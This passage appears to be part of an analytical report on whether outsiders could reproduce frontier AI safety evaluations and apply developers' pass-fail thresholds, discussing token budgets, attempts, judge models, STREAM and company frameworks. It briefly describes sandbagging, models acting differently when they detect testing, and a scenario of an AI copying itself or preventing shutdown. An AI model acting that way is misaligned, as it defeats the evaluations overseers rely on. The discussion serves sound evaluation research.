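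But not every setting matters. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes. Three of them tested two models on two public sets of hacking challenges, Cybench (40 difficult tasks) and InterCode (79 easier ones), changing one setting at a time. Extra instructions to reason carefully made no significant difference, and neither did removing either the Python tool or the command-line tools. The two kinds of tool overlap, so a model can do much of the same work with either. Removing both would presumably have caused a large drop in performance.

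Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Model E did worse at temperatures above 0.85, while Model F hardly changed. Model F could choose each token only from the 64 likeliest candidates, which limited how random its output could get, and Model E had no such limit. Seah and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference. A report that gave the temperature but not the limit on candidates would look complete, but a team that followed it could still get the wrong result.

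### How long may the model work?

Token budgets affect results up to a point. Seah and colleagues used the records of finished runs to calculate how the two models would have done with smaller budgets. With 150,000 tokens, success on Cybench barely reached 5 per cent. The gains tailed off somewhere below a million tokens on both sets of challenges. Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens made almost no difference, even though Model E had hit that limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts. It spent most of the extra tokens on approaches that didn't work.

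Those figures come from models available in mid-2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex can condense its earlier work as it goes, which lets it make steady progress on long tasks. A model like that might keep improving well past a million tokens, so an outsider who set the token budget from the older results could badly underestimate what the model can do.

### How many attempts?

The two teams testing Tarnwell's model differed on the number of attempts, which can change a score more than almost anything else in the specification. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. It has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, and so about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a set of such tasks, it could score about 10 per cent with one attempt at each task, or about 65 per cent if it gets ten attempts and needs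 only one success.

An outsider can't simply convert one score into the other, because the formula assumes that every task is equally hard. The table gives three sets of tasks on which the model scores 10 per cent with a single attempt.

| Attempts per task | All tasks: 10% chance each | Half the tasks: 20% chance; the rest: none | One task in ten: certain; the rest: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
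| 3 | 27% | 24% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 10% |

Seah and colleagues gave each model ten attempts at every task. On InterCode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. So for roughly half of the tasks, the result of a single attempt was partly luck. Developers could remove most of the guesswork for outsiders by publishing how many times the model solved each task.

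They also need to state how they combined the attempts. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI ran each challenge three times and reported the average success rate for a single attempt, because it wanted to know how consistent the model was. On the capture-the-flag challenges, it ran 16 attempts and reported "pass@12", the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, "over the best set of rollouts". A rollout is one attempt, but "best set" is unclear. If the model solves a challenge once in 16 attempts, 12 attempts picked at random have a 75 per cent chance of including the success. If the evaluator picks the 12 best instead, the model scores 100 per cent.

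Which score is fairer depends on the threat model. A hacker who tries ten times knows when one attempt has worked, because the system lets them in. An untrained person with ten different recipes for a toxin may not be able to tell which one is right, so a score that counts the best of ten answers would overstate the danger in that case.

### Who grades the answers?

Tarnwell's script only has to check a pump, but many other tests require an explanation or a plan, which a person or another AI model has to judge. In a second part of the institutes' exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, people and two AI models each judged whether an AI agent had behaved safely. Seah and colleagues found that one judge model disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Sometimes the agent began a harmful task and then stopped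 to ask a question. People failed it for having started, while some judge models passed it because it hadn't finished.

The direction of the disagreement matters as well as the amount. If a judge model disagrees with people on 20 tasks out of 100 and is more lenient every time, the agent's pass rate goes up by 20 points. If half of the disagreements go each way, the pass rate doesn't change. The judge models in this exercise were usually more lenient than the people, though in Mandarin both were stricter.

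McCaslin and colleagues ask for the human graders' qualifications, how many graders marked each answer, whether they knew if it came from a person or a model, and how they settled disputes. For a judge model, they ask for its identity, its instructions, and any check against human graders. They also ask for a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. This correction is important when almost every answer fails, because two graders who each passed a random 5 per cent of answers would agree about 90 per cent of the time.

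### Compared with whom?

A score of 45 per cent means little unless the reader knows how people do on the same test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

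The way expert scores are summarised can also change the result. OpenAI gave 19 scientists a test on mistakes in laboratory procedures. Their median score was 42 per cent and their consensus answers scored 54 per cent, so a model scoring 48 per cent would beat the median scientist but not the consensus. All the models in OpenAI's comparison scored below both. On another test, OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts, which depends mainly on the scores of two or three people. A second team that recruited 12 equally qualified experts could get quite a different threshold. The team would also need to know how long the original experts had, what they could look up and what they were paid, since experts score lower when they are poorly motivated and have no internet access.

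### How certain is the score?

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, 74 to 89, is the range to expect with a different set of similar questions, so another model that scores 87 might not be better. An outsider who reuses the same 100 questions should expect a much narrower range, so the developer needs to say whether its interval covers variation between question sets or between runs on the same questions.

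Repeated attempts make this harder. Ten attempts at each of Tarnwell's 20 networks make 200 results. If all 200 were independent and half succeeded, the margin of error on the success rate would be about 7 percentage points either way. If each network were either easy or impossible, all ten attempts at it would come out the same, so Tarnwell would in effect have only 20 results and the margin would be about 22 points. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends statistical models that account for this kind of grouping. It tested them on results from 22 AI models and found that in many cases they gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than the usual methods.

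### A standard for writing it down

STREAM comes close to supplying the examples that the GovAI rubric lacks, but only for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues think much of it would apply to cybersecurity too. They consulted 23 experts and wrote 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline, and interpretation. Each criterion comes with an example of excellent reporting.

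A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and no points otherwise. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods: roughly how the evaluators prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, which tools it had, and whether they used agent software. If Tarnwell wrote that it gave its model a short instruction, ten attempts, standard hacking tools and a simple agent program, it would probably earn the half point. For the full point, it would need to describe how it arrived at its prompts, with examples if possible, and give the limits on time or tokens, the temperature, and the data for any fine-tuning.

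McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it gets full marks on every criterion. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing marks, as long as it shares them with an independent body that publicly vouches for them.

Reed and colleagues, who all worked on STREAM, used it to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the team counted 23.

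| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

Counting only the best report on each criterion, the three reports met 16 criteria at least partly and eight of those fully. None of the reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. These would be among the most useful things for someone trying to repeat a test.

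The comparison is a little unfair to the companies because STREAM didn't exist when they wrote the reports. Reed and colleagues chose these three reports partly because they were unusually detailed, and their impression is that reporting has been improving. The scoring also took judgement. Usually two of them scored each test separately, and they then settled their differences in a meeting and invited the companies to object.

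A report could earn full marks on STREAM and still not give an outsider enough to run the test. The report must include one sample question, which helps a reader judge how hard the test is, but nobody can rebuild a 300-question test from a single question. STREAM is better understood as a standard for informed criticism that also covers most of what an outsider would need to repeat the test.

Later schemes cover a wider range of tests. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary format and names reproducibility as one of three central problems in current reporting. For *Evaluation Cards*, a separate project, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gathers published results automatically, and applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature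 or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outside parties had given 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers none. The tool reads structured records, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentions only in the prose of a system card. Still, the figures suggest that the gaps Reed and colleagues found are not limited to biology.

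### Several institutes run the same tests

The institutes whose hacking tests Seah and colleagues describe belong to a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists the network's three published joint exercises: a pilot by the United States, Britain and Singapore in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on AI agents in July 2025, which the United States did not join. The search done for that paper found no later exercises.

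The July 2025 exercise is the most informative about what goes wrong. The part on fraud and private information used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests on its own software and sent the results to the other institutes to grade, so this was mainly a test of whether teams would grade alike. After the February exercise, participants had asked the organisers not to show the judge model's verdicts to the human graders.

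Seah and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to rules that nobody had written down, such as whether it is safe for an agent to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. The tasks came from public benchmarks with official classifications, but graders still read some of them differently. Some graders forced every result into pass or fail, while others were quicker to choose "not applicable". The first instructions for the judge models described only the ways an agent could fail, and the organisers had to rewrite them to define a pass as well.

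Translation caused problems that were more mechanical. A translator might change a name in the task but leave it in English in the tool the agent had to use, which made the tool fail. The simulated version of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, did not accept some search terms that the real site accepts, and agents kept using them. In a table of results, an agent that fails because a tool is broken can look much like one that lacks the ability to do the task.

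For the hacking tests, the British, EU and Australian institutes agreed beforehand on a baseline: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens, and the same tools. They also had to deal with the code that translates each model's messages into a form their shared testing software could use, a detail few people would think to put in a system card. Each institute then varied the settings. The choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting they changed. If that holds more widely, an outsider who picks the wrong hacking test because the threat model was vague will probably make a larger error than one who gets the temperature wrong.

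The exercise doesn't show how much teams' results would differ if each had only a document to work from, because these teams had agreed their set-up and kept talking throughout. Reuel and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than their 5 per cent threshold in 52 per cent of cases. But such comparisons are rare, because 98 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one source.

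The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published its first guidance in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always keep the scoring the same, but not necessarily the prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Evaluators who adjust their prompts as they go should record each change, the reason for it, and its effect.

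That advice affects what a developer should publish. Tarnwell's final prompt is enough to repeat the test on Tarnwell's model. To test a new model fairly, an outsider would need to know how Tarnwell searched for a good prompt and when it stopped. The guidance does not cover human studies or how to interpret results, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, although frameworks rely on all three. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will focus particularly on agents next.

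### When the instructions are complete and still not enough

McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to repeat an evaluation even from a highly detailed report, because the developer may have used private versions of the model, the agent software or the test. Tarnwell's copy without refusals would be one such private version of a model. An outsider with only the public product would get refusals where Tarnwell got answers, and could not tell how much of the difference in scores was due to the refusals.

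Even the public product may change. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* accessed commercial models through a service that can route requests to different providers, and acknowledges that it did not record which model snapshot or provider answered. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models anticipate what users need, used each company's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company can rewrite at any time. Once a company retires a model, outsiders can no longer run it.

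An outsider needs access to a fixed snapshot of the model, in both a version that refuses requests and one that doesn't, for as long as anyone relies on the result. This is easiest when the developer has published the weights, since anyone who downloaded them can run the same model years later and can often train away the refusals. For other models, the developer would have to keep old snapshots available to outsiders.

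Publishing the model's answers lets outsiders repeat part of an evaluation. Anyone can run the public scoring program for *SlopBench* on the stored texts and get the same automatic scores, but they can't regenerate the texts without a record of each run and the exact software versions. An ordinary computer can recalculate every number in *There Is No Neutral Harness* from its records in about ten seconds. Such checks are a good way to catch mistakes in grading and arithmetic, but they can't show whether a better prompt would have brought out a more dangerous answer. Developers can also hardly publish answers that contain working attacks.

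An outsider who has the right snapshot will still get somewhat different answers each time. Overall scores can be fairly steady: when the *ProactBench* researchers ran two models three times each, the totals moved by less than 1.6 percentage points. Results on single tasks are much less so, as the InterCode figures show. It makes sense to check whether a repeat falls within the expected range for the total, and not to worry when particular tasks flip. (How to treat a total that lands close to the pass mark is a separate problem.)

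Studies with human participants are the hardest to repeat. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which 15 experts take a test to provide a baseline. Each expert works for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, so the baseline alone would cost up to $24,000 before bonuses. An uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't, usually needs more participants. Suppose Tarnwell expects 20 per cent of people to be able to keep the power off for three days without its model, and 40 per cent with it. It would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

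STREAM's criteria don't cover studies that test how much AI helps people make dangerous pathogens, but McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run them. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to decide who would be a fair substitute. They may have to replace a dangerous pathogen with a harmless one that is easier or harder to make. A study that lasts a few days may miss what a novice could learn in months. Two teams could each make reasonable decisions on all of these points and still choose differently.

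A study is also harder to repeat later. Tarnwell can't use the same participants twice, because they would remember what they had learned. Its control group has ordinary search engines and manuals, and by the time another team repeats the study, those search engines may include much better AI. The measured benefit of Tarnwell's model would then shrink, even if the model had not changed.

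## What makes a pass-fail criterion one that two teams would apply alike?

A second team that repeats Tarnwell's tests on the right model with the right settings, and gets similar results, still has to decide whether the model needs safeguards. The threshold describes a dangerous capability, in this case getting a small gang into a water company's pump controls. The pass-fail criterion is the rule for deciding that the model has reached that threshold, which for Tarnwell means succeeding on at least 10 of 20 practice networks.

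If Tarnwell published only the threshold, each team would have to make up its own rule. Teams could apply a published rule without knowing the threshold, but nobody could judge whether the rule caught the right models.

### The parts of a complete criterion

"10 or more of 20" leaves a lot open. A complete version might look like this (the details are invented).

| Part | Tarnwell's rule |
|---|---|
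| Measure | Networks, out of 20, that the model gets into at least once in ten attempts |
| Cut-off | 10 networks |
| Safety margin | Two networks, because real attackers may find better prompts than the staff did; staff therefore act on a score of 8 |
| Uncertainty | After a score of 6 or 7, staff test 20 fresh networks and act if the total is 16 or more out of 40 |
| Several tests | Tarnwell also runs a study in which novices attack a network with the model's help; reaching the line on either test is enough |
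| Conflicting evidence | If outside testers get a higher score, their score counts unless someone finds a fault in their test and publishes it |
| Who decides | The head of testing; the executive who approves releases can add safeguards but can't overrule a finding that the model has reached the threshold |

The treatment of uncertainty deals with the chance that a model scored low through bad luck, which testing it on more tasks helps to reduce. The safety margin deals with the chance that the testers didn't get the best out of the model, in which case more tasks would only give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework acknowledges this second problem by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people might get out of the model in real use. It says OpenAI takes this into account in its assessments but doesn't give the size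 of the allowance, so another team would have to guess it.

The rule for combining tests can matter more than any single cut-off. Suppose a developer runs three tests with independent results, and the model is close enough to each cut-off to have a 50 per cent chance of reaching it. If reaching one cut-off is enough for the model to count as dangerous, the chance that it does is 87.5 per cent. If it has to reach all three, the chance is 12.5 per cent. Two teams that agreed on the tests, cut-offs and scores but used different rules for combining them would reach opposite verdicts 75 per cent of the time.

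### Two companies that published a number

Numerical criteria are unusual. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies and named two, xAI and Magic, that relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, published its rule in August 2025. To deploy a model, it required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it is under pressure to lie. This was xAI's only numerical criterion for the risk of people losing control of a model.

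An outsider could download the benchmark, run it, and check whether the result was below one half. But xAI also wrote that it uses the system prompt to tell its models not to deceive people, so the result might depend on whether the outsider's test included that prompt. A business that writes its own system prompt could be using a less honest model than the one xAI tested.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has a bigger gap. It reports honesty on "a modified version of the MASK dataset", so an outsider with only the public version would be running a different test. The model card does at least define a lie as a false statement that the model makes knowingly and intends people to believe, so a model that dodges the question presumably hasn't lied.

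xAI had a second number, for biology and chemistry. A model could answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions, from a set that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The set was internal, so an outsider would know the cut-off exactly and have nothing to apply it to. They could write their own questions, but the answer rate would then depend on how cleverly they disguised the dangerous ones.

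xAI (2025) kept both numbers when it revised the framework on 30 December, but neither is in the version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. The company now reviews "risk tiers" that the document doesn't describe, adds "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size, and bases the final decision partly on "an overall judgment". An outsider could have tested a Grok model against xAI's honesty rule in January 2026, at least roughly, but by July there was no published rule to test it against.

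The 2024 AGI Readiness Policy from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set a trigger of 50 per cent accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. Once a model passed that score, Magic had to put proper tests for dangerous capabilities in place before going much further, though the score alone didn't mean the model was dangerous. As METR quotes the policy, Magic would develop those tests with experts before it deployed "frontier coding models".

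An outsider could apply most of this rule too, but they would need to know which problems to use and how many attempts the model gets. The choice of problems matters because LiveCodeBench adds new ones over time, so a score of 50 per cent on problems from early 2024 isn't equivalent to 50 per cent on the latest ones. Magic doesn't seem to have withdrawn the policy, since a later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still lists it beside other companies' updated frameworks.

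### OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology

OpenAI describes its threshold in words. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do without the model, and OpenAI's baseline for that comparison is unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

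The definition uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so a new model doesn't seem harmless merely because the previous one was almost as helpful. But the definition doesn't specify how much help is "meaningful".

Two teams could both read OpenAI's sentence correctly and still disagree about whether the same result meets it. Suppose they each run a study of a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one, and 5 of 50 novices succeed with 2021 tools, compared with 12 of 50 who also have the model. The first team calls this improvement meaningful because the model more than doubled the success rate. The second team disagrees because 38 of the 50 people with the model still failed. It might add that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from about zero to 28 percentage points, so the study hasn't clearly shown that the model helps.

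A description in words can be more precise than this. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, the threshold for help with such weapons assumed that attackers had funding, up to a year, and no specialised expertise at the start, and compared them with people using online resources from 2023. (Anthropic has since moved away from fixed thresholds.) An outsider could more easily design a study from this description, though teams could still have the same argument about 5 and 12 because of the words "significantly assist".

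OpenAI chooses threshold scores for its automated tests in advance, but the framework doesn't include them. A model that reaches one of these "indicative thresholds" may have reached the real threshold. OpenAI can seek more evidence through a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks on the model by experts. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

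The group may conclude that a model is below "High" if the automated tests "did not cross their indicative thresholds". With three tests, that could mean that the model crossed none of the thresholds or that it missed at least one. If a model crosses two of the three, the group could conclude that it is below "High" under the second reading but not under the first. The framework also has no rule for a deep dive that contradicts the automated tests.

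An outsider could therefore copy the last row of Tarnwell's table by appointing a group to decide, but would have to invent most of the other rows. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a blog that scrutinises AI companies' safety practices, also found the biology threshold unclear. The wording dates from April 2025 and may change as OpenAI rewrites the framework.

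### When the score is close to the line

Even a complete rule with a published number won't always give two teams the same verdict. xAI and Magic both set a threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose a test uses that threshold and has 100 independent tasks. Suppose also that the model's true success rate, the average it would get over an endless supply of such tasks, is 52 per cent, just above the threshold.

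On average the model will solve 52 of the 100 tasks. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 5, so it will score 49 or lower about 31 per cent of the time. Two teams using the same model, test and rule will disagree whenever exactly one of them gets such a score. The chance of this is 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or about 43 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if each team tossed a coin.

Adding tasks reduces disagreement, but slowly. With 1,000 tasks instead of 100, the model should solve about 520, with a standard deviation of about 16. A single run falls below 500 about 10 per cent of the time, and two teams disagree about 18 per cent of the time, less than half as often as with 100 tasks.

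This matters little for most models. If the true rate were 60 per cent, two teams running 100 tasks each would disagree only about 3 per cent of the time. But a developer whose models keep improving is likely to have one near the threshold eventually, and the result for that model determines when the safeguards begin.

Improving the pass-fail rule can increase agreement between teams more than adding tasks to the test. The table shows four rules for the 100-task test and how each applies to the model with a true rate of 52 per cent.

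| Rule | Score at which the team acts | Chance that one team acts | Chance that two teams disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cut-off | 50 or more | 69% | 43% |
| Five-point safety margin | 45 or more | 93% | 12% |
| Act unless confident that the true rate is below 50% | 42 or more | 98% | 3.5% |
| Act only if confident that the true rate is above 50% | 59 or more | 10% | 17% |

The last two rules both use 95 per cent confidence. A model whose true rate is exactly 50 per cent has less than a 5 per cent chance of avoiding safeguards under the first rule, and less than a 5 per cent chance of getting them under the second. The rules are equally strict statistically, but they give opposite verdicts on the 52 per cent model nearly every time. A developer that promised to "use 95 per cent confidence intervals" would not have specified whether somebody has to prove that the model is safe or that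 it is dangerous, which decides the result.

No rule removes disagreement completely. If teams act on a score of 42, two teams testing a model with a true rate of about 42 per cent will disagree half the time. But that model's true rate is below the line, so a mistake means putting unnecessary safeguards on a fairly safe model. With a plain cut-off, some mistakes mean releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

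The cautious rule also gives developers a reason to run larger tests. To avoid safeguards, a model has to score 41 per cent or lower on a test of 100 tasks, but it can score up to about 47 per cent on a test of 1,000 tasks, because chance affects the larger test's score less.

All of these figures hold only if the tasks are independent and both teams get the same performance out of the model. Disagreement would usually be higher for tasks that resemble each other. If one team's prompts raise the model's score by five points, the teams' verdicts can differ, and none of the four rules can fix that.

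### Agreeing on the wrong measure

If Tarnwell replaced its networks with a quiz of 10,000 multiple-choice questions about water pumps, chance would rarely move the score by more than one percentage point, so independent teams would almost always agree on whether a model knows a lot about pumps. They still wouldn't know whether it could break into a network, because a model could be very good at either without being good at the other.

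AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes this kind of objection to xAI's honesty rule. It argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with" catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting on aims its developers didn't intend. The post also argues that the framework as a whole does very little to reduce risk, and reports that xAI had not replied.

The details of xAI's framework support the objection. One scenario it mentions is an AI system that copies itself across servers or prevents people from shutting it down. To do that, a model would need to be good at hacking and inclined to use that skill against its developer. Whether a model lies when pressed to is fairly weak evidence about that inclination and no evidence about its hacking ability.

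The threshold of one half is also hard to justify, and xAI gave no reason for choosing it. A model that lied in response to 49 out of 100 questions would have passed, but a person who lied that often under pressure should not be trusted with anything important.

A public benchmark can also stop measuring what it used to. During training, xAI has an AI model judge how serious any bad behaviour is and penalises the model being trained, partly in settings designed to provoke that behaviour. This is a sensible way to reduce lying, but if the settings resemble MASK, the model's score could improve much more than its honesty elsewhere. xAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

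OpenAI's biology threshold has a validity problem too, though a smaller one. The threshold also covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI explains in a footnote that it will prioritize biological tests and use them as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats could be worse. A model that was unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology might therefore stay below "High" when it shouldn't. The framework gives no evidence about how closely the two abilities correlate.

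Even a poor numerical cut-off can still be worth having. A company under pressure to release a model can convince itself of almost any "holistic judgment", but it can't easily ignore a result of 55 when the limit is 50. Employees and outsiders can also see when the company has broken its rule, or when the rule itself is bad. AI Lab Watch needed only one sentence of xAI's earlier framework to make its objection, whereas anyone who objects to the 2026 version must first guess what the tiers are.

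A developer can also fix a poorly chosen numerical threshold. xAI promised in 2025 to add thresholds based on other benchmarks, but instead it removed the ones it had. Several imperfect measures would probably have been better than one. The new version of its framework covers more kinds of risk and allows evidence from experts as well as benchmarks, but outsiders are less able to apply it.

This defence works only if people remember what the number measures. A company that meets a meaningless cut-off can announce that its model has passed a safety criterion, and many readers will conclude that the model is safe. The number could then do more harm than admitting that the company has no good test. The xAI rule seems to me fairly close to that case, because it had so little to do with the risk it was meant to limit.

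METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, covers both problems. It calls for evaluations that are valid and reproducible, and for a safety margin. A developer could meet the validity requirement by publishing its reasons for thinking the score tracks the danger, along with a result that would change its mind. Tarnwell, for example, might write that it will rebuild its practice networks if professional testers find real water companies' networks much easier or much harder to break into.

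### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is there

A test can be useful without measuring the danger itself. To help the gang, Tarnwell's model must at least be able to write simple programs and understand how a network works. If it can't, Tarnwell can rule the capability out without building any practice networks. Tarnwell learns very little if the model can do both, because many harmless models can too.

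Imagine 100 models, of which 10 could really help the gang. A cheap test gives high scores to 9 of those 10, but also to 30 of the 90 harmless ones. Of the 61 models with low scores, 60 are harmless, so a developer can put a lot of trust in a low score. Of the 39 with high scores, only 9 are dangerous, so a high score is mostly a reason to run a better test.

Magic's trigger makes sense as a test of this first kind. A model that is bad at programming problems is unlikely to be a dangerous hacker, even though being good at them is little evidence that a model can attack anything. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, another template, uses the same idea. Under it, a company whose models are well behind the best ones can rely on low-cost evaluations, including a check that its model is below a general capability threshold. The company moves to more thorough tests once its models catch up.

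In tests for whether a capability is present, by contrast, a success is more conclusive than a failure. If the model helps novices break into a faithful copy of a water company's network, there is little room to dispute that it has the capability. If it doesn't, the testers may have used poor prompts or given up too soon, or the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists two responses to sandbagging, either finding a way of testing that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about its alignment tests, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

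Strong models often do too well on the cheap tests for anyone to rule out a dangerous capability, but nobody has yet run the expensive test that would show it. This happened when OpenAI assessed Astra against its highest cybersecurity threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule the capability out, and it immediately tightened security and paused some internal work. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

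The 2025 framework lets OpenAI start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. But it lists three decisions for the Safety Advisory Group: the model has crossed the threshold, it hasn't, or the group needs more research. An outsider who had reached the same point on 7 August could reasonably have chosen more research and left the security controls unchanged until that research was finished. The criterion would have to include "we can't rule it out" as a separate verdict, and state which safeguards apply in the meantime, for both teams to respond the same way.

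## How specific are the frameworks published so far?

Frameworks commonly leave outsiders to guess, as OpenAI's and xAI's do. The most detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers the twelve companies that had published a framework as they promised in Seoul. It builds on ratings that SaferAI, a non-profit, first published in 2024. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria and published their reasons for every score. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards), and risk governance (who decides and who checks).

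The table gives the overall scores and the scores for the two parts that matter most to an outsider working out which risks to test for and where the thresholds are. The last column gives the score for a single criterion, whether third parties repeat the company's evaluations.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Third-party replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
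| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 0% |
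| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 50% |

(SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, to write its framework, as the researchers disclose.)

These scores are low, but they are measured against a deliberately high standard. The researchers call it aspirational and accept that a young field may fall short of industries with decades of practice. METR points out that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophes, which may partly explain why Cohere came last.

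The bottom row is harder to excuse, because a company could reach 54 per cent, three times the median, by copying the highest-scoring practice on each criterion. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best practice came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Amazon, for example, names the encryption standards that protect its models. The researchers acknowledge that a company may find it easier to make ambitious promises when its models are too weak for those promises to apply soon.

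Copying the best existing practices would help companies much more with governance, where those practices together score 75 per cent, than with risk analysis and evaluation, where they score only 39 per cent. Companies can adopt risk committees and auditors from banks, but nobody has yet published a good set of thresholds they could use.

### How a passage becomes a score

Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A framework gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 if it covers part of it with little detail, 50 if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100 only if it meets the highest possible standard. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

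To get full marks for third-party replication, a framework needs a process for independent outsiders to repeat the company's evaluations or run them in its place. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to "publicly release key materials" about how it tests and deploys its models, leaving out anything sensitive, and to ask outside experts for input. The researchers gave this 50 per cent, noting that Anthropic had not committed to having anyone reproduce or audit the results.

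Another grader could reasonably have given Anthropic 25, since it could publish its materials and listen to experts without anyone repeating a test. Yet the score it received was the highest of the twelve companies. All twelve scored zero on a related criterion, which was a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. So even the imaginary company with 54 per cent would not have promised that outsiders could repeat its tests or publish what they found.

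Replication also counts for only 0.75 per cent of the overall score. It makes up 15 per cent of a group of criteria, which counts for 40 per cent of a larger group, which is half of one of the four parts. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether an outsider could implement a framework, and the individual criteria are more useful.

Even the replication criterion scores frameworks on whether they commit to involving outsiders, not on whether they give the detail outsiders would need. If Tarnwell published every setting of its water-company test but had no arrangement with an outside tester, it would score badly, even though anyone with access to the model could repeat the test.

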